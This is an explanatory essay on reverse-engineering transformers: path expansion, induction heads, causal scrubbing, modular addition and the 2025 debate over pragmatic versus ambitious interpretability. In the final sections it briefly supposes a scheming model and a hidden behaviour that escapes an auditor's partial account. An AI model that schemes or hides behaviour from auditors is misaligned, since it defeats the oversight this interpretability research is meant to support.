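$$\text{scores}_i=W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\;W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j$$

Here t_j is the token at position j, and A^h_ij is head h's attention weight from position i to position j. This rewriting, called path expansion, makes every term a complete path from one input token to the output scores. The direct path is the table from the model with no layers, and each head adds a path for every token it attends to.

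Two matrices describe what a head does, and each has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

- The query-key (QK) circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score from each token to each other token. It determines where the head attends.
- The output-value (OV) circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the change in every output score when the head attends fully to a given token. It determines what the head writes.

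Now add a head to the toy model, with queries, keys and values of one number each. Let W_Q = (0, 1), W_K = (3, 0) and W_V = (1, 0), and let W_O write twice the value into the second number of the stream. Multiplying everything out gives

$$QK=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\3&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad OV=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the QK matrix, rows are the tokens the head attends from and columns are the tokens it attends to. Its single entry means that "in" attends to "keep" with a score of 3. In the OV matrix, columns are again the tokens the head attends to. Its entry means that attending to "keep" raises the score of "mind" by 2.

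On the text "keep in", the attention scores at "in" are 3 for "keep" and 0 for "in" itself, so "keep" gets 95 per cent of the attention. The direct path gives "mind" a score of 1, and the head adds 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, for a total of 2.9. This raises the probability of "mind" from 58 to 90 per cent. Running the toy model normally gives the same answer, but the expansion also shows how much each path contributed.

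The softmax inside A is the only nonlinear step in the formula. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that the model runs twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. The second run's output scores are a linear function of the input tokens, so researchers can study where a head attends separately from what it writes.

### Skip-trigrams, and an error the model can't avoid

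Together, the two matrices give rules about three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams, because any amount of text can come between the earlier token and the current one. In one of their models, "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token raise the score of "nes". "K" and "nes" are the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

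Most heads in the one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying. Their OV circuits raise the score of whatever token the head attends to, and their QK circuits attend to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some copying rules exist only because of how the tokenizer splits text. "Ralph" is one token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph, with no space before it, it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier complete "Ralph" and predict "alph".

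A head stores its three-token rules in two separate tables, which forces it to make mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.6 from both "in" and "at", because "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are common. Its OV circuit raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 3 each when it attends to "keep", so the head also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at".

| Earlier and current token | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" |
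|---|---|---|
| keep … in | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| keep … at | +1.8 | +1.8 |

A head that makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because its OV circuit depends only on the token it attends to ("keep") and not on the token it attends from ("in" or "at"). The direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Two heads could handle one phrase each, but that would use up a head that might do something more useful. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights and think accepting them is probably worthwhile for the model, though they didn't measure how much the errors hurt its performance. The example is trivial, but they could predict the mistake from the weights and then explain it.

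Describing a one-layer model as a collection of skip-trigrams is slightly too simple, because each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in a text. Suppose a head at "in" gives "keep" a score of 6, "hold" a score of 3 and everything else 0. In a text of three tokens, "hold", one neutral word and "in", "hold" gets 91 per cent of the attention. Adding "keep" to the text reduces that share to 5 per cent. The effect of "hold" therefore depends on whether "keep" is present, which a fixed list of three-token rules cannot express. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attention depends on all the available tokens.

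Each table also has around 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Some entries are misleading on their own, since a head may have a zero where another head already produces the effect. Elhage and colleagues say they understand a one-layer model as one might understand a very large linear regression. The algorithm is fully known, but nobody can hold all of it in mind.

### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

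To avoid reading billions of entries, they looked for a number that would indicate whether a head copies. Consider two OV circuits for a vocabulary of two tokens:

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With M₁, attending to a token raises that token's own score by 2 and the other's by 1. With M₂, the token helps the other more than itself. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a combination of tokens v that the matrix only stretches or reverses, so that

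$$Mv=\lambda v$$

and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that a combination of tokens raises its own score, as copying requires. The eigenvalues of M₁ are 3 and 1. Those of M₂ are 3 and −1, and the negative one belongs to the combination (1, −1), the difference between the two tokens, which M₂ reverses.

Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their sizes gives one score for each head. The score is 1 for M₁ and 0.5 for M₂. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so it scores near 0. Using this kind of test, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which matched what they saw when they inspected the tables.

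The test can fail, as this matrix shows:

$$M_3=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, so it gets a perfect copying score. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own output score by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on themselves, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. The researchers treat a high copying score as strong evidence, not proof. They also had trouble defining copying. In slightly larger models, for example, some heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which resembles copying although no single token is repeated.

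### Three ways for heads to combine

Without interaction between layers, a second attention layer would only add more skip-trigrams. But heads in the second layer read a residual stream that the first layer has already changed. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to which of the later head's matrices reads what an earlier head wrote:

- In Q-composition, the later head's query depends on the earlier head's output, which affects what the later head matches at other positions.
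- In K-composition, the later head's keys depend on it, which affects which positions match.
- In V-composition, the later head picks up what the earlier head wrote and moves it on to another position.

Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern, while V-composition combines two movements of information into one. If each of two heads attends to the previous token, the pair brings information from two tokens back. The pair has its own attention pattern, the product of the two patterns, and its own OV matrix, so the researchers call it a virtual attention head. With 12 heads in each layer, the output scores of a two-layer model are the sum of contributions from one direct path, 24 paths through single heads and 144 paths through virtual heads.

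To see which heads combine, they measured how much of a first-layer head's output a second-layer head can read. For K-composition, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If h₁ writes in directions that h₂'s keys ignore, the product on top is close to zero. The researchers also subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape would give.

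Most heads in the two-layer model took no part in composition. The exceptions were one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads, which were linked by K-composition. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the token that was about to come next.

### How an induction head works

Those second-layer heads are the induction heads. On the text "Ada Byron met Ada", an induction head raises the score of "Byron":

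1. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies information about each token into the residual stream one position later. The stream at "Byron" now also records that the token before it was "Ada".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the last position from the current token, "Ada".
3. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so each key describes the token before its position.

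| Position | Token | Token described by the key | Matches the query "Ada"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | None | No |
| 2 | Byron | Ada | Yes |
| 3 | met | Byron | No |
| 4 | Ada | met | No |

4. The head attends to position 2. If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, that position gets 99 per cent of the attention.
5. The head's OV circuit copies, so attending to "Byron" raises the score of "Byron".

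If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and writes almost nothing, much as BERT's heads do with separator tokens.

Expanding the attention score in the same way as the output scores gives a term for this mechanism. If the previous-token head attends only to the token just before, the score from position i to position j is

$$t_i^{T}\,W\,t_{j-1},\qquad W=W_E^{T}\,W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\,W_E$$

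For induction, W must give high scores when t_i and t_{j−1} are the same token. In the one-layer models, the content of a key comes only from the token at its own position, so this term doesn't exist. The one-layer head that completes "R" with "alph" does something similar, but only for words that the model represents both as a single token and as several tokens.

An induction head doesn't depend on which words usually go together, so it should work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy. They then checked the weights and found that the induction heads' OV matrices and their matching matrices, W, both had strongly positive eigenvalues, which put these heads at one extreme among all the heads in the model.

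This last check adds evidence beyond the large K-composition that first led the researchers to notice the heads, because the size of a matrix does not determine the signs of its eigenvalues. A large W could just as well match each token with a different one. The eigenvalues therefore support the explanation through the heads' weights, while the random-token test supports it through their behaviour.

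Another mechanism is possible in a model whose residual stream carries position vectors. An earlier head could copy the position of the previous "Ada", and a later head could attend to the position right after it. The models in the study keep position out of the residual stream, so this mechanism can't work in them.

### Removing paths by length

The composition measure suggested that virtual heads were unimportant. But each could be weak while all of them together still mattered. Researchers can't set a virtual head to zero in the ordinary way, because it exists only in the expanded equations and the model never computes it separately. Elhage and colleagues found a way round this that requires several runs on the same text:

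1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output but add nothing to the residual stream. The loss now reflects the direct path alone.
3. Run it with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2 in place of the new ones. Those outputs came from plain embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and single heads, with no virtual heads.
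4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3, which brings in paths through two heads.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the contribution of paths of that length. For example, if the losses were 6.0, 4.0 and 3.9, single heads would contribute 2.0 and virtual heads 0.1.

In the real model, paths through two heads changed the loss only slightly, so almost all of the improvement over the direct path came from paths through a single head. When the researchers divided these single-head paths by layer, those in the second layer seemed most worth studying.

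This experiment keeps the attention patterns fixed at their normal values, so it removes V-composition but leaves Q- and K-composition intact. The previous-token head's most important effect is on the induction heads' keys, and the method counts that effect as part of the second layer's contribution. A first-layer head could therefore look expendable here even though the induction heads would fail without it.

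### The correction

After publication, the researchers found a bug in the diagram that showed which heads compose. It came from a shortcut for large matrices. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a program can find the eigenvalues of a matrix with 50,000 rows by working with one that has 64. The program had applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it doesn't hold. For example, take

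$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Then AB is the zero matrix and has a norm of 0, while BA equals A and has a norm of 1, even though all the eigenvalues of both products are 0.

The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the kind of composition that induction heads need and filtered out other kinds. The corrected diagram still shows the induction heads' link with the previous-token head, so the basic mechanism holds, but the original text was wrong to claim that the model uses almost no other composition. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match on more than one preceding token.

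### What the missing layers hold

In a standard transformer, MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters outside the embeddings. In the 2017 model, for example, each attention layer has four 512 by 512 matrices, or about 1 million parameters, while each MLP layer has two 512 by 2,048 matrices, or about 2 million. Elhage and colleagues point out that their method can explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads work together with MLP layers.

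An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each of its units, so researchers can't multiply its matrices together and read off a table of tokens. They can still find which tokens activate a unit, through the direct path or through each head, and how a unit in the last MLP layer changes the output scores. But this helps only if the unit responds to something they can name. The researchers had little success finding such units, except for some about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected that superposition was the reason. In a February 2023 update, Olah cited later evidence from Black and others that typical units in language models do respond to several unrelated things.

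### Induction heads in larger models

The 2021 paper claimed that large models also contain many induction heads, but left the evidence to a second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues. They studied 34 transformers during training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text.

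They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. A difference of 0.4 nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural, means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which this measure doesn't isolate.

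Weights are much harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's score. A head in a large model can meet this definition without using the mechanism found in the two-layer model.

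In-context learning developed abruptly in every model with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between early and late tokens in the context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there, regardless of model size. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the training loss. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

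The predictions changed in line with the hypothesis. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing a repeated "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. For the largest models, the researchers also had only 15 snapshots of training, so the match in timing is less precise. To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the key before it:

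$$k_j\;\leftarrow\;\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. The change gives keys the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This weakens the common-cause explanation, since a one-layer model cannot combine layers. But the result shows only that this mechanism is enough for the improvement, and large models may have other mechanisms.

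Removing heads gave the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. They had no such results for their full-scale models, and they rated their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
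| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "Medium" for the last entry may be too high. The measured difference stayed at 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but models also got better at predicting the 50th token over that period. Olsson and colleagues note that keeping the same gap from a lower starting loss is probably harder, so other mechanisms may have come to account for part of the gap. They also report that some heads that copy random sequences respond to looser, more abstract similarities. Such heads could explain more than literal repetition, but exactly what they match is harder to establish.

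### Later tests and open questions

Other researchers soon reproduced the basic results and tested the explanation more strictly. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes experiments on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers start with a hypothesis about which connections matter, feed the other connections activations from a different text, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. If the hypothesis leaves out something important, the loss should rise. The eigenvalue scores, by contrast, check two matrices but not whether anything else contributes.

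The idea of composition has also helped researchers study GPT-2, which has MLP layers. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) studies how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The method breaks a head's attention score into a few parts and traces them to the earlier heads that supplied them. The routes it found generally affected GPT-2's performance on the task. The study covers only one narrow task, but it traces Q- and K-composition through a realistic trained model.

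Induction heads have since become a standard test case for new tools. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* is a tutorial that searches for them in a model with billions of parameters and intervenes on them, though it is meant to demonstrate the software and doesn't claim to be rigorous. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* describes methods that split a network's weights into parts, so that researchers can remove any combination of the parts an input doesn't need. Earlier work on such methods had recovered induction heads from a small transformer trained on an induction task. Unlike path expansion, splitting the weights works for MLP layers as well as attention.

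By 2025, researchers had better tools for analyzing MLP layers than for analyzing attention. One such tool replaces an MLP layer with a transcoder, a substitute network whose features are easier to interpret, and graphs how the features affect one another. Transcoders work at one token position at a time, so attention heads still carry all the information that passes between positions. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series that began with the 2021 work, noted that these graphs leave out how attention is computed. In another 2025 article in the series, researchers called the question of why models attend where they do "the core remaining problem". In a two-layer model, a previous-token head and a matching matrix largely explain where induction heads attend. In a large model, the keys and queries may depend on many earlier heads and MLP layers at once.

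## One circuit seen through each earlier method

The induction circuit is simple enough to check the older methods against. Given the text "Ada Byron met Ada", a two-layer model with this circuit raises the score of "Byron" as the next token. A previous-token head in the first layer records at "Byron" that the token before it was "Ada". An induction head in the second layer finds that record and copies "Byron". Experiments on real models show what some of the older methods would reveal to a researcher who didn't know about the circuit, but what the others would reveal can only be inferred from the mechanism.

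### Attention maps

The induction head's map is informative because, at the second "Ada", nearly all the weight falls on "Byron", the word the model is about to predict. Elhage and colleagues showed this pattern on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book and on random tokens. They corrected the map for vector length, much as Kobayashi and colleagues had done, so that idle attention to the start token appeared only faintly.

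The previous-token head's map is a diagonal line, since every word attends mostly to the one before it. Clark and colleagues found four such heads in BERT and listed them among its simple attention patterns. Someone explaining the prediction of "Byron" would look at the last row, see the head attending to "met", and conclude that it supplies a little local context. But the head's main effect on the prediction comes from two positions earlier, at "Byron", and only changes where another head attends. The second head's dependence on the first has been demonstrated, while the claim that a reader of the map would miss it rests on Elhage and colleagues' reasoning, which is hard to dispute.

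Attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each layer has one head that puts all its weight on one token, and rollout averages each map with the identity matrix, as usual. Rollout then attributes half of the final vector at the second "Ada" to the position of "Byron", which is half "Byron" and half the first "Ada". It attributes the other half to the final position, which is half "met" and half the second "Ada". All four tokens therefore get 0.25, including "met", which plays no part in the circuit. Rollout also counts the first "Ada" as content that moved to the end, although it only helps the second head find "Byron".

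Elhage and colleagues offer a partial answer to the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. In an attention-only model, a head's attention map can be taken at face value when the head acts alone, but it can mislead when heads combine.

### Removing a head

Olsson and colleagues showed that removing the induction heads from small attention-only models destroys nearly all in-context learning. In the toy example, removing the previous-token head would leave nothing to match, so all four scores would be 0 and the share of the induction head's attention on "Byron" would fall from 99 per cent to 25 per cent.

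The researcher has to let the model recompute its attention after the removal, since frozen attention patterns would hide this drop. Several induction heads can compensate for one another, so removing one may do little damage, but they may all depend on the same previous-token head. Removal could therefore rank that head as the most important, even though a map suggests it does almost nothing.

### Gradients and the saturated softmax

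Gradient methods estimate a token's importance from the effect of a very small change. The first "Ada" affects the output through the attention score at "Byron". If that score is s and the resulting attention weight is α, then

$$\frac{d\alpha}{ds}=\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

With three other tokens that each score 0, this gives:

| Score of the match | Attention to "Byron" | Effect of a small change in the score |
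|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

The gradient through the softmax shrinks as the head's attention to one word approaches 1, because small changes to the softmax's input then barely change its output. A gradient map would highlight "Byron", whose value vector goes straight to the output, and leave the first "Ada" nearly blank. But if we replace that "Ada" with another name, the match disappears and attention to "Byron" drops to 25 per cent. Covering the first "Ada" would therefore reveal an effect that the gradient map mostly misses. Elhage and colleagues suggest this as a test case for gradient methods but report no experiment.

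Michel and colleagues' importance score for heads is also a gradient, so it should underrate the previous-token head on texts where the circuit's predictions are most confident. Averaging over texts with less confident predictions would reduce this error.

### Probes and the logit lens

A linear probe should be able to identify the preceding token from the residual stream after the first layer, because the induction head reads this information with a matrix and so needs it in roughly linear form. At the position of "Byron", for example, the probe would identify "Ada". It couldn't show that a later head uses this information, or that the head uses it to decide where to attend. To test that, the researcher could replace the information about "Ada" with information about another name and see whether the induction head stops attending to "Byron".

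The logit lens should work at the last position. After the first layer it would give words that commonly follow "Ada", and after the second it would give "Byron". At the position of "Byron", it would probably miss the record of "Ada", because the first head writes that record for another head's keys to read, and the lens only reads what the unembedding reads. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the embedding and unembedding mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for information the lens doesn't show. They also argue that the stream is the wrong thing to study. Since it is a sum, they prefer to trace each part from the component that wrote it to the output.

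These answers about probes and the lens are reasoning, not results.

### Dataset examples and optimised inputs

In the Harry Potter paragraph, induction heads helped predict the later tokens of "Dursley" and "Potters". A researcher who saw only such examples might have concluded that these heads complete surnames. Natural text can't easily rule this out, because the sequences it repeats are so often names and set phrases. Tests on repeated random tokens did rule it out, because the heads continued those sequences too. Drawn curves had served a similar purpose in vision research by letting researchers distinguish a response to curves from a response to clock faces.

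Optimised inputs are more awkward to use because a token can't be changed gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. For example, no token is a small step from "Ada" towards "Byron". Researchers can adjust the embedding vectors instead, but the result may not match any token. They can also try replacing whole tokens one at a time.

Even a perfect search would have trouble with this circuit. The induction head's score is high whenever the current token matches the one before the attended position, whichever token that is. With a vocabulary of 50,000, about 50,000 different tokens would score well. The search would return the token with the strongest match, perhaps a fragment of computer code, and the researcher might mistake the head for a code detector. If the search produced several inputs optimised to differ, they would share only the repetition, and a careful researcher might infer the pattern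 by comparing them.

### What the simple story leaves out

Elhage and colleagues put "fully understand" in quotation marks even for their one-layer models. They claimed less for the two-layer model because they explained one circuit in detail and treated most other heads as a larger set of skip-trigrams.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts by Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the test that swaps in activations from other texts wherever an explanation implies that they make no difference. If the simple explanation of induction is right, the key at "Byron" depends only on the token before it. The researchers could then compute that key from an unrelated text in which some other word follows "Ada", and the model should predict just as well. The general write-up distinguishes this test from finding which components matter, because it also tests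 what information each component processes.

The score is the share of performance that survives the swaps:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{unrelated}}-L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{unrelated}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

L is the loss, and L_unrelated is the loss when the relevant activations come from texts chosen without regard to the explanation. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and unrelated activations raise it to 4.0. If the swaps that the explanation permits give a loss of 3.65, the explanation recovers 35 per cent of that increase.

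That was also the real figure for the simple explanation, according to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a researcher's notes on the work. A revised explanation recovered 86 per cent. In it, the head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and the queries and values could depend on different things than before. This fits the correction to the 2021 paper, in which two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

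The simple explanation was therefore incomplete but not wrong, since a head that matches three tokens is still an induction head. The 86 per cent figure also needs some caution. A vaguer explanation permits fewer swaps, and one that permits none automatically recovers 100 per cent, so some of the improvement may have come from being less specific. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* acknowledges that its final hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people. According to the notes, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris said the work contributed to Redwood giving up some of its research of this kind.

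### A more complete case, and a warning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) came closer to a full account in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network represents each number as positions on a few circles, using sines and cosines. It then combines the two inputs, in effect using the identity

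$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where k runs over a handful of frequencies. Each cosine is largest when c is the right answer. On a clock with five hours, 3 + 4 gives 2. With k = 1, the scores are 1 for the answer 2, 0.31 for 1 and 3, and −0.81 for 0 and 4. On the larger clock, one frequency would leave the neighbouring answers almost level, at 0.998. Different frequencies have different near misses, so adding them makes the right answer stand out.

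The researchers found this structure in the weights and activations, then tested it by removing frequencies. The network failed when they removed the key frequencies, but still worked when they removed all the others. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could check every one. Their explanation covers an MLP layer, a type of layer the 2021 paper could not explain, although it describes what that layer computes better than how its ReLU units approximate the multiplication. The task also has an exact mathematical structure that researchers already knew, unlike most of what a language model learns.

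Even a successful explanation may not be the only one. Consider an invented network that computes "exactly one of A and B" with four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, A + B), h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

g₁ = max(0, A − B), g₂ = max(0, B − A)

output = (h₁ − 2h₂) + (g₁ + g₂), read as "yes" above 0.5

The network still gets every answer right if a researcher deletes either g₁ and g₂ or h₁ and h₂. Deleting g₁ and g₂ leads the researcher to the rule "A or B, but not both", while deleting h₁ and h₂ leads to "A without B, or B without A". Either way, the researcher finds a working circuit and a clear algorithm but misses half of the network.

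Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this happens in trained networks. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on simple logical functions. They found several incompatible explanations that passed the usual tests, both when they looked for a sufficient circuit and then interpreted it, and when they chose an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. They ask whether an explanation has to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter had said much the same about attention. Reading all the weights settles the question for the invented network, because both halves are visible, but the problem remains in a large model because nobody reads all its weights.

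### The cases side by side

The goal of the 2021 work came from the study of InceptionV1, but the networks differ enough to need different methods. The ReLU gives researchers a reason to examine InceptionV1 unit by unit. A transformer's residual stream has no such units, because one could rotate it, adjust every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream is also crowded, because by Elhage and colleagues' calculation, the MLP layers in the first half of a 50-layer transformer together have 100 times as many units as the stream has dimensions. But the stream is linear, so they could multiply matrices across layers exactly, whereas the vision team had to ignore a ReLU.

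An attention score also depends on two tokens at once, whereas a weight between two curve detectors applies to a single input. Still, a transformer has one matrix for each attention head, just as a curve detector has one weight for each relative position. A head that always attends to the previous token plays the same role as one fixed position in a convolution.

| Case | Question | Object studied | Evidence | Share of the model covered | Test of success |
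|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | What excites this channel? | Single channels | Changing the input | Every channel, no connections | Whether people can predict responses |
| Network Dissection | Which concept does it match? | Single channels | Correlation, later removal | Whole layers, for a fixed list of concepts | Overlap with labelled pixels |
| Sentiment neuron | Where is sentiment stored? | One unit | Correlation, then fixing its value | One unit of 4,096 | Sorting reviews, tone of generated text |
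| Curve detectors | How does the network find curves? | Ten units and their inputs | Correlation, changed inputs, weights | About 50,000 weights | A hand-written copy that responds alike |
| BERT's heads | Which words does a head link? | Attention patterns | Correlation | All 144 heads, but not what they write | Beating a fixed-distance rule |
| Head pruning | Which heads does the task need? | Heads | Removal | All heads | Performance afterwards |
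| Attention as explanation | Does attention give the reason for a verdict? | One layer's attention weights | Correlation, altered weights | The last steps of a classifier | Whether the verdict changes |
| Probes and lenses | What information is present? | Hidden states | Correlation | One layer at a time | Accuracy, ideally against controls |
| Causal mediation | Which parts carry gender bias? | Neurons and heads in GPT-2 | Swapped activations | Single components, a narrow set of sentences | Change in the odds |
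| Attention-only transformers | How does the model compute its scores? | Weights | Weights, behaviour, removal | One layer in full; mainly one circuit in two layers | Eigenvalues, repeated random tokens |
| Modular addition | How does the network add? | A whole small network | Weights, activations, removal | Nearly everything, for one task | Accuracy with only the key frequencies |

The tests in the last column differ too much to rank the cases. Beating a fixed-distance rule is a much easier test than writing a working copy of a circuit by hand, as *Curve Circuits* did. Researchers who covered every unit or head usually learned little about how the parts connect, while those who traced connections covered one circuit or one very small model.

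### Was the earlier work already "mechanistic"?

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". It can describe research that makes causal claims about how a network computes something, or any research on a network's internals. It can also refer to the community that grew up around circuits and AI safety, or to everyone who studies interpretability. They argue that much of the disagreement comes from a split between the newer circuits and AI safety community and language researchers who had been studying models' internals for years.

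The case for the older work is fairly strong. Barez and colleagues count much of it as part of the field's history, going back to Hinton's work on distributed representations in 1986. In the 1990s, Giles and others extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. An automaton is a complete list of states and the moves between them, so it comes closer to an algorithm than a map of attention does. Vig and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, from a year before the 2021 paper, also meet a strict causal definition. Elhage and colleagues don't claim that their mathematics is new, and Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion into paths to study what attention networks can express.

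Kadem and Zheng reserve the word for work that intervenes on a model. This definition excludes Clark's work on grammatical heads but includes Michel's head removals, which revealed almost nothing about what the heads compute. Elhage and colleagues distinguish their work by its goal, which was to explain the whole route from input to output instead of describing attention patterns. Michel's study doesn't meet that standard either. The second definition is more useful for judging what was new in 2021, because researchers had been intervening on language models for some time without explaining a prediction from the weights.

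### Is complete reverse engineering the right aim?

Neel Nanda worked on both the 2021 paper and the modular-addition network, and later led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully. He thought that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still help if other safety methods filled the gaps.

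That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team would start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a way to affect today's models.

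Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal within days, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that knowing the mechanism matters most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming. He also pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including in transformers trained with most of their weights at zero. A commenter on the forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the demand for a plan, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, least of all before they had them.

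A later blog post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, criticizes the choice of metric. It argues that if researchers have to beat easier methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scored best, whether or not anyone understood more. Its example is NLAs, which put activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the describing model may make things up.

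The debate between the pragmatic and ambitious programmes was still unresolved in 2026. Barez and colleagues treat them as two of six orientations in the field, and cite several papers from that year that call for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable.

The induction circuit gives each side some support. The simple explanation of it recovered only 35 per cent of performance in Redwood's test, yet it was good enough to predict what the heads would do with random tokens and to suggest a change to the architecture that gave one-layer models in-context learning. A partial account can be very useful for predicting or improving a model, but it is less useful to an auditor trying to rule out a hidden behaviour, which could be in whatever the account leaves out.
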